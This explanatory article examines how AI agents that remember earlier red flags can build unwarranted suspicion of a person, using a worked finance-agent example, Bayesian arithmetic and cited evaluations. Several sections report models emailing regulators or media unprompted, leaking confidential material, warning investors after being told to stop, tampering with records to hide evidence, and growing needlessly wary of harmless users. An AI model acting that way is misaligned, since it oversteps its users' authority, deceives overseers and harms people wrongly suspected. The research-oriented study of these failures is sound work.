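# Self-reinforcing suspicion in AI systems that remember earlier red flags about a person

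## How an AI system comes to hold a suspicion about a person

Self-reinforcing suspicion grows because it shapes how an investigator interprets new events, and the investigator then counts those interpretations as evidence for it. Psychologists have mostly studied it in people, especially police detectives. It can now also arise in AI systems, because companies have begun to give them notes on past events and some authority to act on them.

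The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that take in text and continue it. A company turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools (an email account, a payments ledger, a search function over the company's files) and letting it work through many steps without a person approving each one. An agent that handles payments will eventually come across something that looks wrong. That observation can affect what the agent does a month later only if the model's input then includes some record of it.

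### How an old flag reaches a new judgement

A language model's general knowledge comes from training and is stored in its numerical parameters. These parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model learns nothing lasting from the people it interacts with. It can use information about a particular employee only if that information is in its context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces an answer. The context typically includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the system), the conversation so far, and any files the agent has opened. When the session ends, this text is not carried over to the next one.

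A red flag, or flag, is a stored record that something a person did looked suspicious. It can get into the context in three ways.

An AI system may already hold a suspicion about a person from earlier in the same conversation. If an agent remarks in the morning that an approval looks irregular, that remark is part of the text it works from in the afternoon. When a conversation outgrows the available space, many systems replace the older part with a shorter version, called a "compaction summary". This summary can keep the suspicion but omit the circumstances that would have explained it.

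The flag may also come from long-term memory, which consists of notes that the system stores outside the context and adds back in later sessions. The model often writes these notes itself, and software later selects the ones that seem relevant to the current task. A note about a person therefore tends to reappear just when that person has done something new.

The remaining route is a case file or log that the agent looks up with its tools, such as an audit trail, a support ticket or an old chat channel. It can serve as a memory even if nobody designed it as one, and a human colleague or another agent may have written the entry.

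Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built simulated workplaces in which models learned their own history from such records. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a system prompt describing two months of work on a research project, then read the team's chat logs, found objections it had supposedly raised earlier, and continued the dispute. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 started from a compaction summary of the times it had helped employees raise concerns. Both histories were fictional, but the models continued from them. A person who rereads an old note may remember having had doubts while writing it, but a model in a new session has no such memory to check the note against.

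### A finance agent and five ambiguous events

Suppose a company uses an agent to review its payments. In March the agent notices that the chief financial officer has approved a payment to a new supplier without the usual second signature. Companies ask for two signatures so that one dishonest manager can't invent a supplier and pay it. The agent stores a note about the missing signature. The note is accurate, but the agent doesn't know why the signature is missing. The second signatory may have been travelling, or the supplier may not exist.

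Over the following months the agent comes across five more events.

| Event | If the officer is honest | If the officer is stealing |
|---|---|---|
| A late-night login | Finishing the quarterly accounts | Altering records while nobody is around |
| A deleted chat thread | Tidying up an old conversation | Removing messages to an accomplice |
| A request to hurry an invoice | A supplier is threatening to stop deliveries | Getting the money out before a check |
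| A file forwarded to a private address | Reading it at home over the weekend | Keeping a copy out of the company's reach |
| A changed approval limit | The old limit was holding up routine payments | Letting larger sums through on one signature |

Each of these events is ambiguous, meaning it is about as likely to occur if the person is innocent as if the person is guilty. Real events are seldom so evenly balanced. A forwarded file might be slight evidence of guilt at one company and no evidence at another, but in this example the balance is assumed. An ambiguous event should leave the estimated probability of guilt about where it was, and so should five unrelated ones. An agent that is far more suspicious in September than it was in March has made an error, even if the officer later turns out to be a thief.

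### What agents do with a suspicion

A mistaken note about a person does harm when someone acts on it, and AI agents sometimes act without being asked. In May 2025 the software developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a test of how readily models report the organisation they work for. Browne told each model to act as an internal logging tool and gave it an email tool and documents about a drug company hiding deaths in a clinical trial. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reports that when the system prompt urged the models to "act boldly in service of your values", they contacted government agencies 77.8% of the time and the media 18.9% of the time. Four models contacted the government in every run, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

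Willison, a programmer, attributed the result mainly to that one instruction, which seems right as an explanation of how high the rates were. But in a rerun of the scenario, two models given the same four documents reported different death counts. Claude Opus 4 emailed the US drug regulator about at least 12 deaths, while o4-mini emailed the company's own compliance officer and general counsel about seven. Someone who received only one of those emails could not have known that another model had counted differently.

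Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a test without the urging. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the auditing program that Lynch and colleagues later used. In this program, one model plays the people and simulates the tools that the tested model interacts with. The researchers gave models routine jobs inside fictional organisations, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried signs of wrongdoing in the files. They varied how much independence the model had, whether the leadership was involved, whether the files contained dramatic hints of a cover-up, and whether there was any wrongdoing.

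The models' responses depended a good deal on how independently they were working. Those that expected to report back to a human user mostly told that user what they had found and did nothing more. Models also tended to complain internally, going to outside authorities only when the organization's leaders were clearly implicated. This complicates the finance example, because a chief financial officer is one of those leaders. The dramatic hints measurably affected only two of the models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

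The last variation is the most relevant to mistaken suspicion. In one scenario, the company was pouring clean water into the ocean. The files described the practice as safe but also contained messages about keeping it "under wraps". Some models still tried to report the company, though less often than when the wrongdoing was real. Anthropic took this as support for the idea that models respond partly to the form of a story, separately from its facts. If so, an old flag might make a late login or a deleted thread look like part of a story about wrongdoing. This is an inference, since the experiment involved no earlier flags.

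In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues ran a cleaner control. They asked models to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the review with mundane content, the rate fell to zero, so the model was at least reacting to something in the file. But DeepSeek v3.2 never added a warning. When the researchers changed only the recipient, Kimi's rate was 88% for the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for its landlords. What an agent discloses evidently depends on much more than the strength of the evidence.

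In the most recent of these tests, models rarely tried to pass confidential material outside the organisation, doing so in nine of 260 runs. Lynch and colleagues placed 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The agent found files that contradicted the result and raised the matter, but the leadership told it to drop the subject. Over 20 runs per model, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to pass material outside the company in three, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. The scenario and instructions differ too much from Browne's to treat the two sets of figures as a trend. The researchers were also looking for failures, and they searched harder in some models than in others.

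Another of their scenarios is closer to the finance agent's case. A startup founder has moved $35,000 of company money into a personal account and asks an agent running on the founder's laptop to send investors a figure that omits the money. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the figure, then found stronger evidence, passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer, and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. The researchers wrote the founder as guilty, but they point out that the warning was irreversible and that a model that might be mistaken about its user's guilt does better to refuse further help. Ignoring the evidence is not a safe default either. In 13 of 20 runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in ways that could hide evidence against the founder.

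Developers now measure unrequested disclosure as a fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing" among the concerning behaviours the company scores over about 3,200 simulated sessions per model. Opus 5 scored lower than the earlier models compared, or within noise of them.

The main danger to the chief financial officer is probably a sentence in a routine report, which is much more likely than an email to a regulator. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with another agent that cheated, and each wrote a final report. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90.0% of its reports when it had no reason to expect an auditor and in 96.7% when it did. Claude Sonnet mentioned it in 86.7% either way, and the other models in 0% to 20%. The cheating there was real, and the cheater was a program rather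 than a person. A company will generally want its agent to mention real cheating, but the same habit would put a mistaken suspicion in front of the officer's colleagues.

One safeguard is to check such reports before they do damage. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that machines should be able to report wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them, but only within an institution that screens and verifies the reports. Their design protects a report only if it goes through an authorised channel and passes several tests. One test requires the claim to be coherent and not contradicted by highly reliable evidence. This would stop a report from an agent that had misread a ledger. It would do less for the officer, because ambiguous events don't contradict an accusation of theft. The March payment and the five later events can form a coherent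 story of theft, even though the explanation that the officer works late and dislikes clutter is also coherent.

### When a suspicion becomes self-reinforcing

Nearly all these experiments showed the model clear wrongdoing and asked what it would do. The finance agent's problem is different because it lies in how the evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent reviews the late-night login with the March note in its context. It easily interprets the login as a sign of guilt and stores a second note: "Login at an unusual hour, possibly connected with the irregular payment." When the chat thread disappears, the agent already has two notes, and the deletion looks like a third sign. By the time the approval limit changes, the file has six entries.

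An auditor who opened that file would see six warnings over half a year from an attentive reviewer. Only the March entry is based on something that looked irregular before the agent was suspicious. The agent added the other five because of the entries before them, and each then helped to justify the next, which makes the suspicion self-reinforcing. The example does not show how often this happens with real language models.

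A single false alarm is a smaller problem than self-reinforcing suspicion because it doesn't make the next mistake more likely. If the agent flags the March payment and a colleague then finds the second signature in another folder, the matter closes and the agent has made one mistake. Self-reinforcing suspicion can start without a false alarm. The March note in the example is true, and the officer may even have broken a rule that day. The error comes later, when the agent lets the note affect how it interprets other events.

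Self-reinforcing suspicion also differs from a better-known problem in automated decision-making, in which developers retrain a system on the outcomes of its own flags. Suppose a fraud detector sends investigators to certain branches of a bank. They find some fraud there, as they would anywhere they looked hard, and the bank adds those cases to the training data for the next version, which sends investigators to the same branches more often. That loop works by changing the model's parameters, takes months, and affects everyone who resembles the people in the data. In the finance example, the parameters never change. The loop runs through a handful of notes about one person and can repeat every time that person does something. Deleting the notes would end it at once, whereas a retrained detector would stay biased even if the bank deleted every case file.

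## When an earlier red flag is good evidence

Deleting the finance agent's notes would end the loop, but it would also throw away evidence. The March payment did lack a second signature, and officers who steal presumably approve such payments more often than honest ones do. Without the notes, the agent would treat this officer like any other and might never connect the March payment with a later irregularity.

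Losing track of a flag can have serious consequences. Dupré reports in *Too Little, Too Late* that OpenAI flagged and closed a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that its owner then opened another. In February 2026 that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Nobody can say whether recognising the returning user would have prevented the attack, but the earlier flag was relevant to anything the user later typed about violence. In a letter to a Canadian minister that month, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of people who repeatedly break its rules.

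### How much the March payment should count

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds. If 1 officer in 100 is stealing, the odds of guilt are 1 to 99, meaning one thief for every 99 honest officers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of attempts to apply probability theory to evidence in court, gives the rule in this form:

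posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the estimated probability of guilt before the event being assessed, and the posterior is the estimated probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the event is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of guilt, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

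Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 finance chiefs have each just paid a new supplier for the first time, and that 100 of them are stealing. The second signature is missing for 30 of the thieves (30%) and 495 of the 9,900 honest finance chiefs (5%). A missing signature is therefore six times as likely when a finance chief is stealing as when they are honest, so its likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 6 gives 6 to 99, or a probability of 6/105, about 5.7%. A direct count gives the same answer, since 30 of the 525 finance chiefs with a missing signature are thieves.

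The agent was right to store the note, because the missing signature makes theft nearly six times as likely as before. But the officer is still about 94% likely to be honest.

The five later events, from the late login to the changed approval limit, are ambiguous by assumption, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 6 to 99. In September the agent should put the probability of theft at 5.7%, the same as in March.

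An unusual event is evidence of wrongdoing only if it is more common among wrongdoers than among other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child abuse case in which a prosecutor pointed out that a couple's child rocked back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. If 3% of abused children rock too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, a login at two in the morning may be rare, but it gives the agent no evidence of theft if it is equally rare among thieves.

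After March, any login by this officer has a 5.7% chance of being a thief's, up from 1%, so in one sense the login does look worse. But the whole increase comes from the missing signature. If the agent stores the login as a further warning, it double counts the missing signature, letting one piece of evidence raise the estimate of guilt more than once.

### Why the order of the evidence should not matter

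Multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the five ambiguous events had come first, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 99 through all of them and then risen to 6 to 99 when the agent noticed the missing signature. The philosopher Gardiner states the general principle in *The Commutativity of Evidence* that the order in which someone gets evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe from it. Gardiner uses the principle against a popular account of how people should respond when their equals disagree with them, but it also applies to a ledger.

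It also gives a company a way to check its agent without knowing whether the officer is a thief. If the agent reads the same six records in two different orders and reaches two different estimates, at least one estimate is wrong.

The principle applies when an agent stores facts, such as "logged in at 02:10", but not when it stores impressions, such as "suspicious login". What the agent read earlier may already have influenced its impression, so combining that impression with the earlier flag could count the flag twice.

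### Linked and unrelated events

Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, the flag should change how the agent reads other evidence. Suppose that in May the officer approves a second payment to the same new supplier. Companies pay most of their suppliers more than once, so a second payment is unremarkable on its own. It is more suspicious when the first payment lacked a signature, because a thief who has invented a supplier will probably send another invoice, whereas an honest officer who skipped a signature was perhaps dealing with an emergency that won't recur.

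The table extends the invented figures to cover this.

| Officers | Stealing | Honest | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who have paid a new supplier | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| First payment lacked a signature | 30 | 495 | 5.7% |
| Paid the same supplier again | 40 | 3,960 | 1% |
| Both | 18 | 99 | 15.4% |

Forty per cent of the thieves and 40% of the honest officers paid their supplier again, so the second payment has a likelihood ratio of 1 when the agent knows nothing else. Among officers whose first payment lacked a signature, 18 of the 30 thieves (60%) and 99 of the 495 honest officers (20%) paid again. For this officer, the second payment therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the odds of being a thief rise from 6:99 to 18:99.

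The order in which the agent learns the facts still makes no difference. An agent that learned of the second payment first would rightly ignore it, because that fact alone has a ratio of 1. When it then discovered the missing signature, it should use a ratio of 18 instead of 6, because a signature was missing for 45% of the thieves who paid twice and only 2.5% of the honest officers who did. The combined ratio is 18 in either order, since 6 times 3 equals 1 times 18. The agent only has to weigh each new fact given the facts it has already counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same method to DNA databases, where a suspect's match and the failure of everyone else in the database to match are connected facts.

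To tell whether a new event is linked to the flag, the agent can check whether knowing about the flag changes the event's probability, first assuming the officer is honest and then assuming the officer is stealing. If neither probability changes, the event is unrelated to the flag and should carry the same likelihood ratio whether or not the agent has seen the flag. If either probability changes, the event is linked to the flag, and the agent has to recalculate the ratio taking the flag into account.

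Unless the agent assumes honesty or guilt before asking whether an event is linked to the flag, every event will seem linked, because the flag makes theft more probable and theft makes many other events more probable. In practice, an agent could be required to name the connecting fact. The officer's identity should not qualify, since every event in the file involves the same officer. "This invoice comes from the supplier in the March note" would qualify. The changed approval limit would also have a connecting fact if it let that supplier's invoices through on a single signature.

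Links between events can also work in the suspect's favour, and people have gone to prison because a court overlooked one. Sally Clark, a British mother, lost two infant sons in 1996 and 1998. At her murder trial, a paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, squared it, and told the court that the chance of two natural deaths was about 1 in 73 million. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the multiplication assumes that the deaths were independent, but a family's genes or surroundings may predispose it to such deaths, in which case a first natural death would make a second less surprising.

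The finance agent could make this mistake with a second unsigned payment in the same month. If it treated the two payments as independent evidence, it would multiply their likelihood ratios, 6 times 6, to get 36 and a 27% probability of theft. But if the second signatory was on leave for all of March, any payment that month would lack the signature, whoever approved it. The second missing signature then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 5.7%.

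### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI has built a system on the idea that an earlier warning sign can change what a later message means. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about things a user said earlier that bear on safety. The notes currently concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are written by a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses a summary in a later conversation only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for an unspecified "limited time". The company distinguishes the summaries from ChatGPT's general long-term memory and says that mental health professionals advised on when to create them and how long they should count.

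This reasoning is sound when the events are linked. Suppose a user writes about wanting to hurt a former partner, and a week later asks how to find out where someone lives. Many harmless people ask that question, but among people who have threatened a particular person, those who mean it have more reason to ask than those who were only venting. The request therefore has a higher likelihood ratio after the threat than it would have alone. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had made the general point that a message can look harmless by itself while a pattern across conversations suggests something more worrying.

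To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote test conversations imitating high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, the gains were 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a gain of 52% could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%.

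The company also checked the summaries. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying for anyone whose words a model has summarised, because an inaccurate summary brings an error into every later conversation that uses it.

None of these figures shows how often a summary makes ChatGPT wary of somebody harmless. The safe-response tests used only conversations that OpenAI designed to be dangerous. OpenAI also tested everyday chats and found that their quality was broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference. That is reassuring about most conversations, but the risk of unfair treatment falls on people who have a summary on file and later ask for something innocent, such as someone who wrote angrily about a former partner in spring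 and asks in summer how to sharpen a kitchen knife. OpenAI published no rate of unwarranted caution for such people.

To see why that rate matters, suppose 10,000 users with summaries make an ambiguous request, and 100 of them mean harm. Raising the number of safe responses to those 100 from 50 to 76 would be a gain of 52%. If the same change made the model needlessly wary of 2% of the other 9,900, it would affect 198 harmless people. That may well be worthwhile when the alternative is helping someone commit a murder and the 198 only get a slightly stiff reply, but not if the wariness leads to a closed account or a call to the police.

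OpenAI relies on people for those more serious steps. Trained reviewers examine flagged accounts in context because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems can pick up a signal without fully capturing what the user meant. Users can also appeal. The company has announced no comparable review of safety summaries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, and it would be a natural place to publish a figure for unwarranted caution.

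### Anthropic's guidance on wariness

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave and is used directly in training them. In one example of a red flag within a conversation, a user asks how to whittle a knife so that they can kill their sister. Claude should refuse, although it should explain if the user asks only how to whittle a knife. Claude may also be warier of the user from then on, even if they claim to have been joking or move on to another request.

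This permission to be wary lasts until the end of the interaction. OpenAI's summaries carry over into later conversations, which would have mattered in a case like Tumbler Ridge but also keeps a person under suspicion for longer. The knife example is also a much stronger flag than most. Very few people without violent intentions announce a plan to kill a relative, so the likelihood ratio is large, and some wariness about the next request is reasonable even if that request adds no evidence.

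Anthropic balances this by asking Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message in the same context and to pick the best response across all of them, which amounts to choosing a prior. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are curious or want to stay safe, and assuming malice would insult them. The constitution lists needlessly assuming bad intent among the faults that make Claude "more annoying and less useful".

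The exercise can include an earlier flag along with the rest of the context. Of 1,000 finance chiefs with the same unsigned payment on file, about 57 would be stealing. What the agent should do depends on the stakes. Anthropic observes that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm. By that standard, a 57 in 1,000 chance of theft is ample reason to ask the finance chief for the missing signature, which takes an honest one a few minutes to provide, but not to tell the board that its finance chief is stealing.

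### Should whoever judges an event always see the flag?

People who argue for remembering red flags often go further and claim that, because a flag is evidence, anyone who judges the person should always be able to see it.

1. The flag makes guilt more probable.
2. A judge should use all the relevant evidence.
3. A judge who sees the flag will give it the weight it deserves.
4. So a judge should see the flag whenever the person's conduct is in question.

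The first premise holds for the March payment because the example stipulates a likelihood ratio of 6. A real company would have to estimate that ratio. It could search its ledgers for proper payments that lacked a signature to estimate roughly how often honest officers skip one. Estimating how often thieves skip one would be much harder, because few companies have caught enough dishonest finance chiefs to work out a rate. The prior is also hard to justify, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* discusses this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the priors. If the company takes its 1% from officers who have already attracted suspicion, the prior includes some of the flag's effect, and multiplying by 6 counts it again.

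*Legal Probabilism* recommends trying a range of plausible values when nobody can agree on an exact one. The range is wide here.

| Prior probability of theft | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 6 | Likelihood ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 16.8% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 24% | 51% |

Strong evidence makes the choice of prior less important. In an American paternity case from 1983, the genetic match had a likelihood ratio of 1,121, so any prior above about 0.8% gave a probability of fatherhood over 90%. A missing signature is far weaker evidence, so an agent that reports "5.7%" without stating its assumptions overstates its precision.

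Criminal records provide some of the best support for the first premise because researchers can count them. In *The Relevance of Bad Character*, Redmayne (2002) used figures from England and Wales to compare people released from custody with the general population. Over two years, the former prisoners were 19 times as likely to commit fraud or forgery, whatever crime they had been imprisoned for. Redmayne concluded that a defendant's record will usually be informative enough for a court to hear it. One objection is that police tend to look for suspects among people they already know, so innocent suspects are also more likely than the average person to have a record. This makes a defendant's record weaker evidence of guilt than the comparison with the general population suggests. Redmayne considers this objection and still thinks records carry real weight.

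A flag, such as one missing signature, is much weaker evidence than a conviction, which records that a court has found someone guilty. Even a conviction may show little. In *Regina v Hanson; Regina v Gilmore; Regina v Pickstone*, decided in 2005, England's Court of Appeal held that earlier convictions can support a charge only if they show a propensity to commit that type of offence or to be dishonest, and that a single conviction often will not show this.

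The premise that a judge should use all the relevant evidence is hard to deny as a rule for estimating probability, but courts deliberately break it. Alexi's *What is the test for adduced evidence of bad character?* reprints a 1973 explanation by the British judge Lord Simon that the law keeps out evidence of bad character because the prejudice it creates grossly outweighs its value as proof, not because it is irrelevant. This is a reason to doubt the third premise rather than this one, since prejudice would do no harm if jurors gave the record its correct weight.

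The legal scholar Levanon worries that someone with a record who has resisted the temptation to reoffend may be convicted because people with records are more likely to offend. Levanon calls such errors tragic in Aristotle's sense and suggests that this may make them particularly unfair. The objection has less force against an agent that asks for a missing signature than against a court that sends people to prison, but it would apply to a company that dismissed an officer largely because of an old note.

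People judging a case seem to weigh an earlier record better than Lord Simon's warning suggests. Redmayne cites simulations in which hearing of an earlier conviction raised the average estimate of guilt from 50% to 66% among mock jurors and from 40% to 60% among magistrates. Both shifts imply a likelihood ratio of about 2, far below the figure of 19 for fraud. A recent conviction for a different kind of offence did not produce more guilty verdicts. But the participants were judging one case with one record, and self-reinforcing suspicion builds up over a long series of events.

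Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because "the person's conduct is in question" confuses two tasks. One is to estimate how likely it is that the officer is stealing, which requires including the March payment. The other is to decide how much a particular login adds to the evidence. If the login is unrelated to the payment, its likelihood ratio is the same with or without the flag, so a reviewer can work it out from the access logs and the officer's usual hours alone. Whoever keeps the overall estimate can then multiply the two ratios, using each once. But a reviewer does need to know about the flag to assess a second payment to the March supplier. A reviewer who did not know about the missing signature would give that payment a ratio of 1 instead of the correct 3, and would underestimate the risk of theft.

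## How a suspicion can produce evidence for itself

The finance agent can go wrong by counting the March payment again whenever the old note reappears in different words, or by letting the note change how much weight it gives an unrelated event. Either error raises its estimate of the officer's guilt, although nobody has learned anything new about the officer.

### Counting one missing signature twice

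*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes the philosopher Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The second copy adds no evidence, so treating it as support would be double counting.

An agent with a memory can easily do the same. Suppose that in April it writes a monthly summary mentioning "concerns about an irregular supplier payment", and that in May its memory software puts both the March note and the April summary into its context. If the agent treats them as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 6 twice, raising them from 1:99 to 36:99. That is a probability of about 27%, instead of the 5.7% it would get by counting the concern once. If the agent also counted a board report that quotes the summary, the odds would rise to 216:99, or about 69%.

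Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, give the correct rule that an estimate should depend only on the distinct original observations behind the reports. The note, the summary and the board report all go back to one missing signature, so together they count as a ratio of 6. The researchers also tested two small language models that they had trained on correct probabilities but not specifically on this rule. After eight further reports that only repeated old evidence, each quoting the model's own previous estimate, the models' odds had shifted by a factor of about three on average. Training on the rule removed roughly nine tenths of the shift, measured in log-odds.

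Reports can also overlap in part, like two newspapers that rely on the same wire service. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for reports with normally distributed errors. If the errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), then k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 1 the reports are copies and any number of them is worth one. With ρ at 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5, and even a thousand are worth less than two. The missing signature has a lower ceiling still. A colleague who opens the ledger and confirms that the signature is missing removes any doubt about whether the agent misread the page, but a signature that is certainly missing still has a ratio of only 6.

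Telling the agent to count each source once can reduce double counting, but it can also backfire. Shao and colleagues told several models exactly how the reports in front of them depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly without further help, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three identical copies as about 2.9 separate reports. The instruction to count once helped Haiku with copies. But when reports from the same source were in fact independent, it raised Opus's typical error from almost zero to about 21 percentage points, because Opus followed it and discarded good evidence. An agent therefore needs to know where each entry in its file came from rather than rely on a blanket rule.

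### Reading five ambiguous events as signs of guilt

Double counting needs a repeated report. The other error needs only new events and a slight tilt in how the agent reads them.

The late login and the four events after it each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of theft should stay at 5.7%. Suppose instead that the agent, with the March note in its context, judges each event to be twice as likely for a thief as for an innocent person.

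| Latest event | Odds of theft | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signature | 6 to 99 | 5.7% |
| Late-night login | 12 to 99 | 11% |
| Deleted chat thread | 24 to 99 | 20% |
| Hurried invoice | 48 to 99 | 33% |
| Forwarded file | 96 to 99 | 49% |
| Changed approval limit | 192 to 99 | 66% |

By September the agent thinks the officer is probably a thief, on the same evidence it had in March. No single step looks reckless, because somebody might express a ratio of 2 as "possibly connected with the irregular payment". But together the five misreadings multiply the odds by 32, nearly as much as counting the missing signature two more times, which would multiply them by 36. Even with a ratio of 1.5 for each misreading, the agent would end up with a 32% probability that the officer is a thief.

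In the invented population of 10,000 finance chiefs, 525 had a missing signature, and 30 of those were stealing. If all 525 then had the same kind of half-year, the agent would give each a 66% chance of being a thief, which implies about 346 thieves rather than 30.

An observer can also detect the error without knowing who is guilty. A rational reasoner doesn't expect its estimate to rise or fall on average, because if it expected to become more suspicious, it should be more suspicious already. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Suppose late logins really were twice as common among thieves, occurring in 40% of their months and 20% of honest officers' months. Then 60% of thieves' months and 80% of honest officers' months would have no late login, a ratio of 0.75, so a month without one should lower the estimate. An agent that writes a note about every late login but none about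 the months without one can only become more suspicious.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the property to test whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. The paper found that it often did, with models moving further towards whatever they already favoured.

### How a wrong belief can last for ever

The five events contained no real information, so nothing in them could have corrected the agent. Most investigations also turn up evidence that points the right way, but even a lot of it may not correct a biased reader. The economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) showed this in *First Impressions Matter* with a mathematical model of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

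In their model, a reader weighs two hypotheses, here guilt and innocence, and at first thinks them equally likely. Independent signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the truth with probability θ (theta), which is greater than ½. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the reader currently favours, the reader misreads it as support with probability q. The reader never misreads a supporting signal, is unaware of this bias, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. Since all signals are equally strong, the reader's belief depends only on the lead, meaning how many more signals the reader has counted for one side than the other.

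Suppose the officer is honest but the reader has come to favour guilt. The next signal points to guilt, misleadingly, with probability 1 − θ, and the reader counts it for guilt. It points to innocence with probability θ, and the reader then counts it for guilt anyway with probability q. So the chance that guilt gains a point is

(1 − θ) + qθ

If this is more than ½, the wrong hypothesis tends to extend its lead. Rearranging gives qθ > θ − ½, and dividing by θ gives

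q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

This is the condition in Rabin and Schrag's fourth proposition. Above the threshold, the reader has some chance of becoming permanently convinced of the wrong hypothesis. At or below it, the reader eventually abandons every wrong belief and becomes sure of the truth.

With θ = 0.75 and q = 0.5, three signals in four are accurate and the reader misreads half of those that contradict its current view. This q is above the threshold of 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. While the reader wrongly favours guilt, guilt gains a point with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The chance r that a lead of one ever disappears satisfies r = 0.375 + 0.625r², because either the next signal cancels the lead, with probability 0.375, or the lead grows to two and must then shrink by one twice. This gives r = 0.6. The other solution, r = 1, applies only when the lead tends to shrink. A reader who is one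 step wrong therefore has a 40% chance of never getting back to even. By the same reasoning, a reader who is one step right has a 6/7 chance of never returning to even.

A reader who starts at even odds gets a misleading first signal a quarter of the time, and then has a 0.4 chance of never returning to even. The probability of leaving for good on the wrong side is therefore 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. For the right side it is 0.75 × 6/7, or about 0.64. Otherwise the reader returns to even and begins again. The share of readers who end up wrong is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.64), or about 13%. Rabin and Schrag give the exact figure, 7/52. One misleading signal is enough to make a reader 75% sure of the wrong hypothesis, and a reader who starts out that sure has a 48% chance of ending up wrong.

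The next table applies their formulas to signals of different quality, with q at 0.5 in the last two columns.

| Accuracy of signals (θ) | Threshold for q | Ends up wrong from an even start | Ends up wrong after one misleading signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 34% | 72% |
| 67% | 25% | 24% | 62% |
| 75% | 33% | 13% | 48% |
| 90% | 44% | 2% | 20% |

The level of bias above which a wrong belief can become permanent falls towards zero as signals get closer to coin tosses, because weak evidence does little to correct the belief. Above that threshold, a longer investigation mostly makes a wrong belief firmer.

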